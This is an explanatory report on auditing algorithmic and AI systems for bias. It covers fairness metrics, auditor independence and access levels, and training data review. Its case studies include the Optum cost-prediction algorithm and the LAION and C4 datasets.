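# Auditing AI systems for bias in stages: training data review, black-box testing and impact simulation

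## What a bias audit is, and its three stages

A bias audit uses a structured method and a stated standard to check whether a system disadvantages particular groups of people. The systems are mostly computer programs that rank job applicants, score borrowers, flag benefit claims for fraud or help doctors decide whom to treat first. Social scientists have long sent out matched pairs of testers, alike except in one respect such as ethnicity, to see whether a landlord treats them differently. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) traces the auditing of algorithms back to those field experiments.

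Most such systems are built around a model, a set of rules that a computer has derived from past examples, called the training data. For a hiring tool, these might be ten years of job applications, each with a label recording the outcome that the model learns to predict, such as whether the company hired the applicant. In *Checklist for AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell (2023) distinguishes the model from the system, which is the whole technology around it, and from the process, which runs from when a case arrives to when somebody acts on the decision. An auditor has to say which of these is under audit, because the way people use a model can change its effect. A recruiter may overrule a biased model, or may consult a fair one only about candidates the recruiter already doubts.

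### Bias, treatment and impact

"Bias" has a technical meaning and a moral one. In statistics it is a systematic deviation from a standard, as with a kitchen scale that always reads 20 grams heavy. Bias in this sense can even be desirable, as Galdon Clavell points out, but in debates about AI the word has become a catch-all for unfairness and discrimination. A model can have one kind of bias without the other. A model that overestimates every applicant's income by 5% is statistically biased but doesn't necessarily disadvantage any group. If a firm's managers have passed over women for years, a model that accurately predicts its promotions has no statistical bias against the firm's records, but it repeats the managers' unfairness. Bias audits use statistical tools to look for unfair disadvantage, and those tools can mislead when the records used as the standard are themselves unfair.

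A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, that the law or the auditor's standard forbids as a basis for discrimination. A proxy is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. For example, a postcode can correlate with race.

Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, as when a screening program takes ten points off every applicant who enters "female" on the form. Disparate impact arises when a rule that is neutral on its face disadvantages a group. A minimum height for a warehouse job, for example, applies to everybody but turns away more women than men. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, from the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (1978), call this adverse impact and generally count it as discrimination unless the employer has validated the procedure, for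 instance by showing that it predicts job performance. Deleting the sex field from the application form would end the disparate treatment in the first example but would not change the effect of the height rule.

### The basic measures

Suppose a hiring tool screens 200 men and 100 women and selects 100 of the men and 35 of the women for interviews. Suppose we also knew who could do the job, and it was 110 of the men and 55 of the women, or 55% of each group. Of those selected, 80 men and 28 women could do the job.

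| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | people selected ÷ people in the group | men 100/200 = 50%; women 35/100 = 35% |
| Impact ratio | group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group | 0.35/0.50 = 0.70 |
| Four-fifths rule | an impact ratio below 0.8 calls for scrutiny | 0.70 is below 0.8 |
| Demographic parity gap | one group's selection rate − the other's | 50% − 35% = 15 percentage points |
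| False positive rate | unable people selected ÷ all unable people | men 20/90 = 22%; women 7/45 = 16% |
| Precision | able people selected ÷ all people selected | men 80/100 = 80%; women 28/35 = 80% |

The tool selected 73% of the able men for interview but only 51% of the able women. An auditor who looked only at precision would still find it even-handed, because in each group four in five of the people selected are able. The measure is part of the standard, so an auditor ought to choose it before seeing the numbers.

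The measures also differ in what the auditor must know. Selection rates require only the decisions and each person's group. Precision also requires the later performance of the people the tool selected. The false positive rate further requires knowing whether the rejected applicants would have performed well, which an employer rarely knows because it never saw them work. A false positive benefits the person in hiring but wrongly accuses them in fraud detection.

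As a first step, Galdon Clavell recommends computing both a difference and a ratio, p₁ − p₂ and p₁/p₂, where each p is the rate of some outcome in one group. For selection rates, the difference is the demographic parity gap, and the ratio is the impact ratio when the most selected group's rate is the denominator. Both are worth computing because a small difference can accompany a low ratio. Selection rates of 2% and 1% differ by one percentage point and have an impact ratio of 0.5, while rates of 90% and 75% differ by fifteen points but pass the four-fifths rule with a ratio of 0.83.

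Under the EEOC guidelines, a ratio below four-fifths is "generally" evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if the numbers are small and the difference is not statistically significant. The guidelines also take a "bottom line" approach, so the agencies will usually not expect an employer to examine the separate parts of a selection process that shows no adverse impact overall. A skewed screening model could therefore go unexamined if later interviews evened out the totals.

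The rule's legal standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines reflect an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Auditors can still use the ratio as a measure whatever happens to the regulation.

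### What makes a check an audit

Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, define an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, typically of compliance with standards set beforehand. Without a standard, a table of selection rates only describes results, and nobody can say whether 0.70 is a failure. The evidence must also suit the claim. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, take three conditions from aircraft certification: an independent external auditor, a traceable procedure that follows a standard, and tests at the same level as the fault. Under the last condition, an auditor must test the whole system to assess a fault at that level, so one who has examined only the training data cannot yet say whether the system's decisions are biased.

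An auditor may be internal, contracted or independent. Internal auditors work for the organisation whose system they examine. They usually have the most access, but organisations rarely share their results with outsiders, and Verma and colleagues report that the public does not regard internal auditors as independent. Contracted auditors are outsiders paid by the organisation. Independent auditors have no contract with the organisation and may be regulators, university researchers, journalists or campaigning groups.

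Many writers refer instead to first-, second- and third-party audits, but they disagree about what "second-party" means. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) defines a second-party auditor as one under contract. In *Pragmatic auditing* (2024), it can be another team in the same organisation or a customer with inside information. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) uses the term for the other party to a contract, such as a public body that buys the software or a firm hired by that body. Readers therefore learn little from the phrase "second-party audit" on a report's cover unless they know who paid for the audit.

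Who pays the auditor is the better guide to whether an audit is independent. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) classes work by outside contractors as self-assessment unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which covers safety and security at the leading AI companies, lists such safeguards, which would work equally well for a bias audit: disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and cooling-off periods for people who move between industry and auditing.

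Sources disagree about whether journalists and academics carry out "audits". *Outsider Oversight* follows the convention that they do not, although they have succeeded in exposing faulty systems. Verma and colleagues apply the word to the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of a risk score used in American criminal justice. The wider usage seems more sensible, because an outsider who states a standard and publishes the evidence has met the definition, and much of what the public knows about biased systems comes from such people.

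### What the auditor can reach

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) sorts auditors' access into levels. With black-box access, the auditor can only submit inputs and study the outputs. With grey-box access, the auditor also sees some of the model's inner workings, such as the probabilities it assigned to its possible answers. White-box access is full access to the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training) and the freedom to train it further. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers information about how the system was made and is used, including documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the results of the company's own tests.

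Sources differ on whether white-box access includes training data, which matters a good deal for a bias audit. Casper and colleagues place training data outside the box. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes white-box access as typically excluding it, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) defines white-box access to include the weights, the training data and the pipeline that produced them. A company could therefore promise "white-box access" in good faith and still withhold the records that a data review needs, so an agreement with an auditor should list by name the items the auditor will receive.

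How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim the audit is meant to support. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that black-box access is the minimum, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system under audit and because an auditor can query a program many more times than a hiring manager would tolerate. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but warn against relying on them alone, because a system may pass simple statistical tests for non-discrimination while undesirable biases remain in its underlying reasoning.

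### Three questions, and the life cycle behind them

The work of a bias audit falls into three stages, each with its own question.

1. Training data review: what did the system learn from? The auditor examines where the data came from, whom they cover, what the labels record and which inputs act as proxies.
2. Black-box testing: what does the system do? The auditor submits cases, or collects decisions already made, and compares the outputs across groups.
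3. Impact simulation: what follows for people? The auditor builds a model of how the decisions change people's circumstances and runs it forward to estimate the effects on groups.

Galdon Clavell wrote the checklist for the expert programme of the European Data Protection Board, the EU body that brings together national data protection authorities, but the views are the author's own. It traces bias through eight "moments", which help to show where auditors look at each stage. Each moment is a step at which one thing stands in for another and something can be lost. The table lists them in order. The hiring examples and the matching to stages are this report's additions, for illustration.

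| Moment | How it could go wrong in a hiring tool | Stage that looks there |
|---|---|---|
| World → Data | The company kept records only of people who applied online | Training data review |
| Data → Population | The records describe engineers, and the tool will also screen sales staff | Training data review |
| Population → Sample | Developers drop incomplete forms, which are commoner among applicants with foreign degrees | Training data review |
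| Sample → Variables + Values | "Good employee" becomes "high rating from a manager" | Training data review |
| Variables + Values → Patterns | The model links career breaks with low ratings | Training data review can suggest it; black-box testing can check it |
| Patterns → Predictions | Applicants with career breaks, many of them mothers, get low scores | Black-box testing |
| Predictions → Decisions | Recruiters read only the twenty highest-scoring applications | Black-box testing, if it takes in the recruiters' choices |
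| Decisions → World | Rejected applicants miss a year's experience and apply again with thinner records | Impact simulation |

If the company trains its next model on records that the current one helped create, the result is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions shape the data it later learns from.

Most of the effort in Galdon Clavell's method goes into examining what happens before and after the model runs, because a model with excellent accuracy figures can still do harm in use. The auditor begins with a model card, which summarizes the system's purpose, data, variables and known error rates, and then draws a system map that shows the model alongside the people and procedures around it. A system cannot pass on its statistics alone, since the audit also covers whether its use is proportionate and whether the people it affects had a part in its design. Galdon Clavell concedes that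 an audit starts from an existing system, so it does not prompt anyone to ask whether the system should exist.

The checklist also has a short version for inspectors who cannot work through all eight moments. They should define the protected groups, test the output, examine the training data and calculate fairness metrics. This version puts the output before the data and omits the step from decisions back to the world, as probably happens in practice when time is short.

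### Order and coverage in practice

No single standard sets the three stages or their order. Casper and colleagues found no widely adopted norms for AI audits as of January 2024, and Verma and colleagues still listed the lack of standard tools and metrics among the obstacles in 2025. Audits are also divided in other ways. Kun describes a seven-stage scheme that Ojewale and colleagues drew up from interviews with experts and a review of 435 auditing tools. Its stages are, in order, discovering harms, choosing principles, two kinds of information gathering, analyzing performance, communication and advocacy, with no separate stage for training data.

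A company that audits its own product can follow the life cycle from the beginning. Outsiders usually start with the second stage, black-box testing, because they can only get at inputs and outputs. According to *Addressing the regulatory gap*, white-box access is open to first parties and possibly to second parties. For auditors with no access, Galdon Clavell describes the "adversarial audit", in which the auditor scrapes a website, interviews users, pools data that users donate or creates fake profiles to see how the system responds. Such an audit can supplement a cooperative one or stand alone. An audit with minimal access can also build momentum for greater access, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap*, so black-box testing sometimes comes first and leads to a review of the training data.

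Davis and colleagues provide the best recent count of what published audits cover. They searched six databases in November 2024, screened 4,259 documents and kept 58 in which the audit examines how the parts of an AI system interact with each other and with their surroundings.

| Part of the system | Documents that deal with it |
|---|---|
| Data and input | 87.9% (51 of 58) |
| Model | 67.2% (39) |
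| Output | 65.5% (38) |
| User interaction | 48.3% (28) |
| Deployment | 51.7% (30) |
| Wider social and technical surroundings | 77.6% (45) |

These figures don't come from a sample of bias audits. Of the documents reviewed, 44.8% assess lack of bias, 31.0% fairness and 25.9% non-discrimination, probably with some overlap, and healthcare is a much more common setting than hiring. The reviewers also chose documents for their attention to whole systems, which partly explains the high share for the wider surroundings. Davis and colleagues cite a separate count of responsible AI measures by Rismani and colleagues, in which over 57% target the model and 3% the full system. The methods the reviewers found for deployment include user surveys, scenario tests, ethnographic studies and monitoring after release, so a document can deal with deployment without simulating its effects.

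Nearly two-thirds of the 58 documents propose an audit method rather than apply an existing one. About three-quarters take an internal approach, more than half do not specify an auditor, and fewer than 5% refer to an established standard or certification. Davis and colleagues conclude that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal audit.

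## What a training data review examines

A training data review examines the data's source, composition, labels and proxies, in that order. Reviewers can, in principle, check the source from documents, but they need the records themselves, or a good sample of them, to check the other three.

### Source

The auditor first finds out who collected the data, from whom, when and why. The purpose of collection matters because people record what their own work requires. For example, an insurer records the treatments it paid for, so its database omits untreated illnesses. A developer who uses that database to predict illness will have no data on those cases.

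Much of this information belongs in a datasheet, a document that the makers of a dataset publish alongside it. Gebru and colleagues proposed the idea in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), borrowing it from the electronics industry, where components come with a sheet describing how they perform. The makers answer questions about why they created the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses suit it, how they distribute it and who maintains it. Two of the questions are especially useful in a bias audit: whether the dataset identifies subpopulations such as age groups, and whether the makers kept the raw data, which an auditor needs in order to see whom the cleaning removed.

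Galdon Clavell also wants inspectors to look for a documented reason for choosing each source and a record of how the developers filled in missing values, because filling them in can create bias. Suppose a lender replaces every missing income with the average for all applicants. If poorer applicants leave the box empty more often, the data will overstate their incomes.

Dataset documentation often lacks detail. Verma and colleagues report that developers in a fast-moving industry tend to see writing it as slow and optional work. Even a full datasheet is only the makers' account of the data. An auditor with access to the data can test parts of that account with little effort, for example by counting the records for each year and region the makers list.

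### Composition

The auditor compares each group's share of the data with its share of the population that the system will serve. If only one hospital will use the tool, the auditor should compare the data with that hospital's patients rather than the national census. If women make up 20% of the records but 40% of the future patients, their share of the data is half what it should be.

*Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (2025) gives two examples from cardiology. The risk score from the Framingham Heart Study worked well for white populations of European descent but overestimated risk in other populations. The developers of SCORE2, a European score for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease, divided Europe into four regions and adjusted the score to the average risk in each. Analyses from the Netherlands nevertheless found that SCORE2 performs worse for people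 of low socioeconomic status and people of non-Dutch origin.

Combined groups need their own check, because two attributes can each look well represented while their combination is nearly absent. Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2026), in *Unmasking LAION-5B*, use a measure called Ducher's Z, which compares how often two attributes occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

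- If the combination is commoner than expected, Z = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (largest possible share − expected share).
- If it is rarer than expected, Z = (observed share − expected share) ÷ (expected share − smallest possible share).

Z measures the association between two attributes on a scale from −1 to 1, where zero means no association. Suppose 40% of 1,000 job applicants are women and 30% are over fifty. If sex and age were unrelated, 12% would be women over fifty. If only 3% are, Z is (0.03 − 0.12) ÷ (0.12 − 0), or −0.75, a shortfall that checking sex and age separately would not reveal. Those 3% are also only thirty people, too few for a model to learn much about them or for an auditor to measure its errors precisely. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues leave out groups that make up less than 1% of their data because Z becomes unreliable for groups that small.

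A dataset can contain equal numbers of examples from each group and still be more informative about one group than another. *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation* (2025) found that, in a set of medical scans, tumours in the younger patients were 66% larger in volume than those in the older patients and varied more in size. Even if a developer balanced the number of scans by age, segmenting the tumours could still be a different task for each group.

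Checking composition is the easiest of the four steps, which may be why it gets so much attention. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* that it gets too much, because underrepresentation contributed less to discrimination in their experiments than biased labels combined with proxies.

### Labels

Label errors can be random, in which case they mostly add noise, or they can depend on the group. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) uses "label bias" to mean systematic error in the recorded outcome. For example, a judge wants to know who will commit another crime, but the records show only arrests, which depend partly on where police patrol. In medicine, a recorded diagnosis reflects the clinician's judgement and the patient's access to care as well as the disease, according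 to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026).

Automatic labelling can add errors of its own. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (Jones and Glocker, 2025) gives the example of a language model that extracts disease labels from radiology reports less accurately for some languages than for others. In the tumour experiments, training a model on biased machine-made labels amplified the bias, even though the training data were balanced by age.

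(Many papers call a stand-in label, such as arrest for crime, a "proxy", which is not the same as a proxy input.)

An auditor cannot establish label bias from the dataset alone. Suppose the records show heart disease in 8% of men and 4% of women. Women may have less heart disease, or doctors may miss more of it. These explanations call for different responses, but the labels look the same under both. Jones and Glocker argue more generally that opposing causal accounts can be constructed to fit any training set equally well, so every measure of bias rests on an assumption about how the data arose. Ceccon and colleagues are more hopeful and propose measures that detect particular biases without outside information. These may help an auditor decide where to look first, but concluding that a label is unfair still requires outside evidence, such as laboratory results, a survey or a second expert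 reading of a sample.

The auditor then uses that evidence to compare the recorded labels of people from different groups who are equal on the more direct measure. An invented example shows why this comparison matters more than the model's accuracy. Patients in two groups have equal medical need, with five chronic conditions each. Those in Group A have poorer access to care and spend $7,000 a year, while those in Group B spend $10,000. If a hospital offers extra help to anyone whose predicted spending reaches $8,000, a model that predicts spending accurately will qualify Group B for help and exclude Group A.

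| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic conditions per person | 5 | 5 |
| Spending per condition | $1,400 | $2,000 |
| Actual spending | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Predicted spending | $7,000 | $10,000 |
| Prediction error | $0 | $0 |
| Offered extra help | Nobody | Everybody |
| Conditions needed to qualify, at the same spending per condition | 6 | 4 |

The model predicts spending perfectly, yet its impact ratio is zero. Testing its accuracy would not reveal the problem, because the error is the choice of spending as the label. Removing group membership from the inputs would not help either, because the model would still make the same predictions from last year's spending.

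### The algorithm that predicted cost

The best-known case of label bias closely resembles this example. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial program that American health systems used to choose patients for "high-risk care management", which offers extra nursing and appointments to people with complex needs. The program used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's total medical costs for the following year. The researchers had access to the program's inputs, scores and objective, and to the patients' later health records. Outsiders seldom get this much access for a commercial system.

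"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" covers primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically identified patients with risk scores above the 97th percentile for its care management programme, and referred those above the 55th to their doctors to consider for enrolment.

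The researchers' main test was for calibration, which means that people with the same score have the same average outcome, whatever their group. In symbols, E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White], where R is the score, Y is the outcome and E is the average. They ran the test twice, using a different outcome as Y each time.

The program showed little bias when judged by cost. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score, averaging 4.8 active chronic conditions at the 97th percentile, compared with 3.8 for White patients. The two measures gave different results because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

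A review that compared average spending without accounting for illness would have missed this gap. Average spending in the sample was higher for Black patients, at $8,442 against $7,540, because they were sicker. At equal levels of illness, the health system spent less on them.

A count of chronic conditions depends on diagnosis, so it might carry the same bias as spending. The researchers therefore also looked at laboratory results and vital signs. At the same score, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia, and higher cholesterol. If doctors underdiagnosed Black patients, the count would make the gap in health look smaller than it is.

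To estimate the bias's effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the two groups were equally healthy at the threshold. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. News reports often repeat this figure, but it describes an ideal case, because the simulation used patients' actual health, which is not available to any model in advance.

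A second experiment gives a better idea of what a developer could achieve. The researchers trained three models the same way, each on a different label, and compared the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's predicted risk.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs that this group accounts for | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
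| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

A training data review examines the label a model is trained to predict, because a reasonable label can still produce bias. "Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019) compared a model trained to predict patients' healthcare costs with one trained to predict their number of active chronic conditions. Switching the label from cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group, with a modest loss of accuracy in predicting cost. Both labels were defensible, and cost was the industry's usual choice.

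The paper does not name the program's maker, but KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified the seller as Optum. The maker repeated the analysis on its own national data, covering 3,695,943 patients, and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. In an experiment on the maker's data, the researchers and the maker tried a label that combined health with cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. The experiment did not test a revised product in use.

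Optum nevertheless called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to news coverage archived in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. The company said that the cost model was only one element in choosing patients and that the doctor's expertise mattered most. In the study's data, however, 19.2% of the patients who enrolled were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected from random selection among patients with similar scores. The difference was not statistically significant, which suggests that doctors at this hospital, at least, did little to correct the scores. According to other coverage in the database, New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or produce evidence against the study.

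*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method meant to make this kind of flaw easier to find by measuring how readily a model learns each possible label for each group. In a test on the cost problem, its developers took 1,024 patient records, 3% of those available, balanced them by race and compared the same three kinds of label. They report that this sample was enough to identify the least biased label. The method could therefore be useful to an auditor whom a company allows to see only a sample of its database. However, it can only compare labels that somebody has already recorded.

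### Proxies

A proxy test measures how much the other inputs still reveal about the protected attribute after a developer has removed it. The steps are simple:

1. Take the inputs that the system may use, without the protected attribute.
2. Train a separate model on part of the data to predict the protected attribute from those inputs.
3. Measure how well it does on records it has not seen.
4. Remove the most informative input, retrain and measure again, to find out which inputs carry the information.

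The auditor needs data on the protected attribute, such as race, for this test, even if the company has never given it to the system under audit. Companies that try to be fair by not collecting data on race therefore make the test harder.

Accuracy is a poor measure of the result. If 90% of applicants are men, a model that always guesses "man" is right 90% of the time but has learned nothing. Ceccon and colleagues use the AUC (area under the curve). For sex, this is the chance that the model gives a higher "female" score to a randomly chosen woman than to a randomly chosen man. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

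Jones and Glocker ran this test on medical images, and some of their results show how widely the answer varies.

| Image | Attribute predicted | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the back of the eye | Sex | 0.64 |
| Skin image | Sex | 0.72 |
| Skin image | Age, under 60 or not | 0.80 |
| Chest X-ray, two datasets | Race, White or non-White | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| Chest X-ray, two datasets | Sex | 0.98 and 0.99 |

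If an auditor's model can accurately predict a protected attribute from the other training data, a model trained on that data could treat the groups differently without ever receiving the attribute. High accuracy does not prove that it does so. Chest X-rays, for example, reveal sex partly because they show anatomy, and a model may not use that information. Low accuracy is not conclusive either, because the auditor's model may have been too simple, or the information may be in a few records that hardly affect the average.

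The danger is greatest when the labels are also biased, and a formula in Jones and Glocker's paper explains why. Let x be the image, y the label and a the patient's group. Then:

p(y | x) = Σₐ p(y | x, a) · p(a | x)

The model's prediction is a weighted mixture of one rule per group, and the weights, p(a | x), depend on how clearly the image reveals the group. If the image reveals nothing about the group, everyone gets the same mixture, and correct labels in one group can make up for bad labels in another. If it reveals the group almost perfectly, the model can learn a separate rule for each group, including a wrong one. Jones and Glocker tested this by labelling 25% of the sick patients in one group as healthy. They found no significant loss of accuracy where the AUC for predicting the group from the image was below 0.9. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group tended to lose the most accuracy.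 This threshold comes from eleven combinations of dataset and attribute, all of them medical images, so auditors shouldn't treat it as a general safety limit.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues offer a rule for deciding whether to remove a strong proxy when the labels are biased. The developer should drop an input if, with the other inputs held fixed, it is correlated in one direction with the label and in the opposite direction with the true outcome. Suppose two people have the same arrest record, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. A model trained on arrests will give that person the higher risk, because more police means more arrests. But where there are more police, it takes fewer offences to build up the same record, so if neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person has probably offended less. Including neighbourhood therefore moves the prediction in the wrong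 direction. The rule is difficult to apply because the true outcome is usually unobserved, so somebody has to argue for the direction of its correlation with the input.

They also tested the idea on the data that Obermeyer's team released, a synthetic version that protects patients' privacy. One model predicted cost from all 150 inputs, and another from the 128 that remained after past spending and demographics were removed. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who would go on to have at least three chronic diseases and enrolled more Black patients, so the extra inputs had made the tool less accurate about need and less fair.

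Removing a protected attribute can also do harm. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* (2024) describes a disease-risk model that used family history, and those records were less complete for Black patients. Without race, the model underestimated their risk. Including race helped it account for the incomplete histories, and Black patients then made up 74.4% of the half of patients with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1%. Auditors can use a proxy test to find inputs that need examination, but the decision to keep or drop one depends on what it measures and how well it does so for each group.

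### Data that nobody can read in full

The four steps suit a table with one row per person, but models that generate text and images learn from billions of web pages and pictures, few of which record anyone's race or sex. These datasets also often lack labels like those in hiring data, and the closest equivalent for an image is its caption. Auditors have to draw samples, use other models as classifiers to guess who appears in them, count which words accompany which groups, and check what the makers filtered out.

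LAION, an organisation that publishes huge lists of links to web images with their captions, has received more of this scrutiny than most. Its datasets LAION-400M and LAION-5B helped to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the earlier audits. In 2023, Birhane and colleagues found significant hateful content in samples of the captions. A year later, Birhane and others reported that models trained on a larger LAION dataset could be more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals, so collecting more data had not reduced the problem. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in 2023 after reports of harmful content and released a cleaned version in 2024.

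Dominguez-Catena and colleagues audited the cleaned version by sampling about a million links. Of these, 46% still led to a usable image, and the team found 79,902 faces large enough to analyse. For a share p in a sample of n faces, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the 37,331 faces in the English half of the data, the margin is at most 0.51 percentage points.

That precision accounts only for random sampling error. The dead links may have led to different kinds of pictures, and the classifiers make mistakes. One classifier, FairFace, estimated that 57–61% of the faces were male, while another, DeepFace, estimated more than 70%. The gap is many times the margin of error, although both found more men than women, most faces between 20 and 39, and a White share of 50–60%. On its own benchmark, FairFace correctly identifies White faces 93.7% of the time and other faces 75.4%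 of the time, so the classifier has a racial bias too. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues accept that they can't yet separate the dataset's bias from that of their tools.

Choosing a benchmark is also harder for a generative model, which may serve almost anybody. One comparison set the White share against 16%, roughly an equal split among six racial categories, but no real population is divided that way. An auditor has to say which benchmark they chose and why.

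Sampling is also a poor way to find rare material, so auditors need targeted searches for it. If one image in a million were illegal, a set of five billion images would contain about 5,000 illegal ones, but a random sample of 464,000, the number Dominguez-Catena and colleagues downloaded, would more likely than not contain none.

Girrbach and colleagues ran their classifiers over every image they could still obtain from LAION-400M, about 376 million. They labelled nearly 200 million pictured people by apparent gender and race. They labelled 42% as men and 35% as women, and most of the rest as unclear. For more than half of these people, the classifier could not assign a race. To check the race labels, two people labelled 648 of the images by hand. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the classifier's agreement with the humans averaged 0.64, while the humans' agreement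 with each other was 0.65. A better classifier would not score much higher, because people disagree about race when they judge it from a photograph alone.

The researchers also used the classifications to measure how often each group appeared in images associated with crime. They found the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and, excluding unclear cases, compared each group's share of these images with its share of the whole dataset. Men's share was 57% higher in the crime-related images, Black people's was 51% higher, and Middle Eastern people's was 206% higher, or about three times their share of the whole dataset. White and East Asian people's shares were each 22% lower. The count does not distinguish a suspect from a victim or a police officer in the same picture, so it measures how often a group appears in connection with crime rather than how often captions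 accuse its members. A model that learns from the captions may also fail to distinguish these roles.

Finally, the auditor should examine the data that the developers removed. The standard example is C4, a collection of English web text that Google built from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Google removed every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and offensive terms. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the dataset and studied the pages this filter had excluded. The filter had removed an estimated 42% of text in African American English and 32% of text in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6% of text in White-aligned English. If the filter is treated as a selection process, the shares of African American and White-aligned English it kept give an impact ratio of 0.58/0.94, or about 0.62, well below four-fifths. The filter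 also disproportionately removed pages that mentioned sexual orientation, many of them neither obscene nor offensive.

Developers of image generators now often filter training data with a scorer, a model that rates how attractive a picture is, and keep only the pictures above some threshold. To test a scorer for bias, such as by skin tone, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026) recommends changing one attribute at a time within real photographs. It found that simple tests on synthetic images gave wrong results for both the direction and the size of the bias. Whatever the filter, an auditor needs the discarded items, or the raw source and the filter's code, because the finished dataset does not show what was removed.

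## Whether biased data means a biased system

After a training data review, people often draw one of two conclusions about the system itself. The first is that skewed data make a discriminating system. Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. The training data are skewed against a group.
2. A model trained on them learns the skew.
3. Nothing between the model and the decision removes it.
4. So the system disadvantages the group.

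The second conclusion is that balanced data make a fair system. According to this argument, if every group appears in equal numbers and the developer has deleted the protected attribute, the model learns equally well from each group and cannot tell them apart, so it will treat them alike.

An auditor can establish the starting point of either argument by reviewing the data. The later steps are claims about training and use, and researchers have found exceptions to all of them in experiments.

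### Whether the model learns the skew

Whether biased data produces a biased system depends on the kind of skew. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged seven datasets often used in fairness research. They either removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data, or kept everyone but changed some of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones. They then tested each model on unaltered records and compared the groups' true positive rates, which are the share of people labelled as meriting the favourable decision who get it.

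The table gives six of the eight comparisons, with the gaps in percentage points. The last column shows how well the other inputs predict the protected attribute, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Outcome predicted (attribute) | Original data | Group removed | One in five favourable labels flipped | All favourable labels flipped | Proxy strength (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income over $50,000 (sex) | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 | 0.93 |
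| Income over $50,000 (marital status) | 36 | 29 | 43 | 63 | 0.99 |
| Disease on a chest X-ray (sex) | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 | 0.998 |
| Skin condition (skin type) | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 | 0.89 |
| No reoffending (race) | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 | 0.69 |
| Employment (race) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 0.68 |

Leaving a group out altogether widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight comparisons, while flipping a fifth of its favourable labels did so in four. In the income data, mislabelling one in five of the high-earning women did as much harm as removing every woman. Leaving a group out probably matters less because a model can learn a pattern from one group and apply it to another, for example if education predicts employment in much the same way for everyone.

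Flipped labels did the most damage where proxies were strong, as Jones and Glocker's formula predicts. Where proxies were weak, as in the employment data, the model selected fewer people from both groups, which made it worse but not necessarily more discriminatory. But the test records were random samples of the original datasets, so the gaps do not include any bias already in the original labels.

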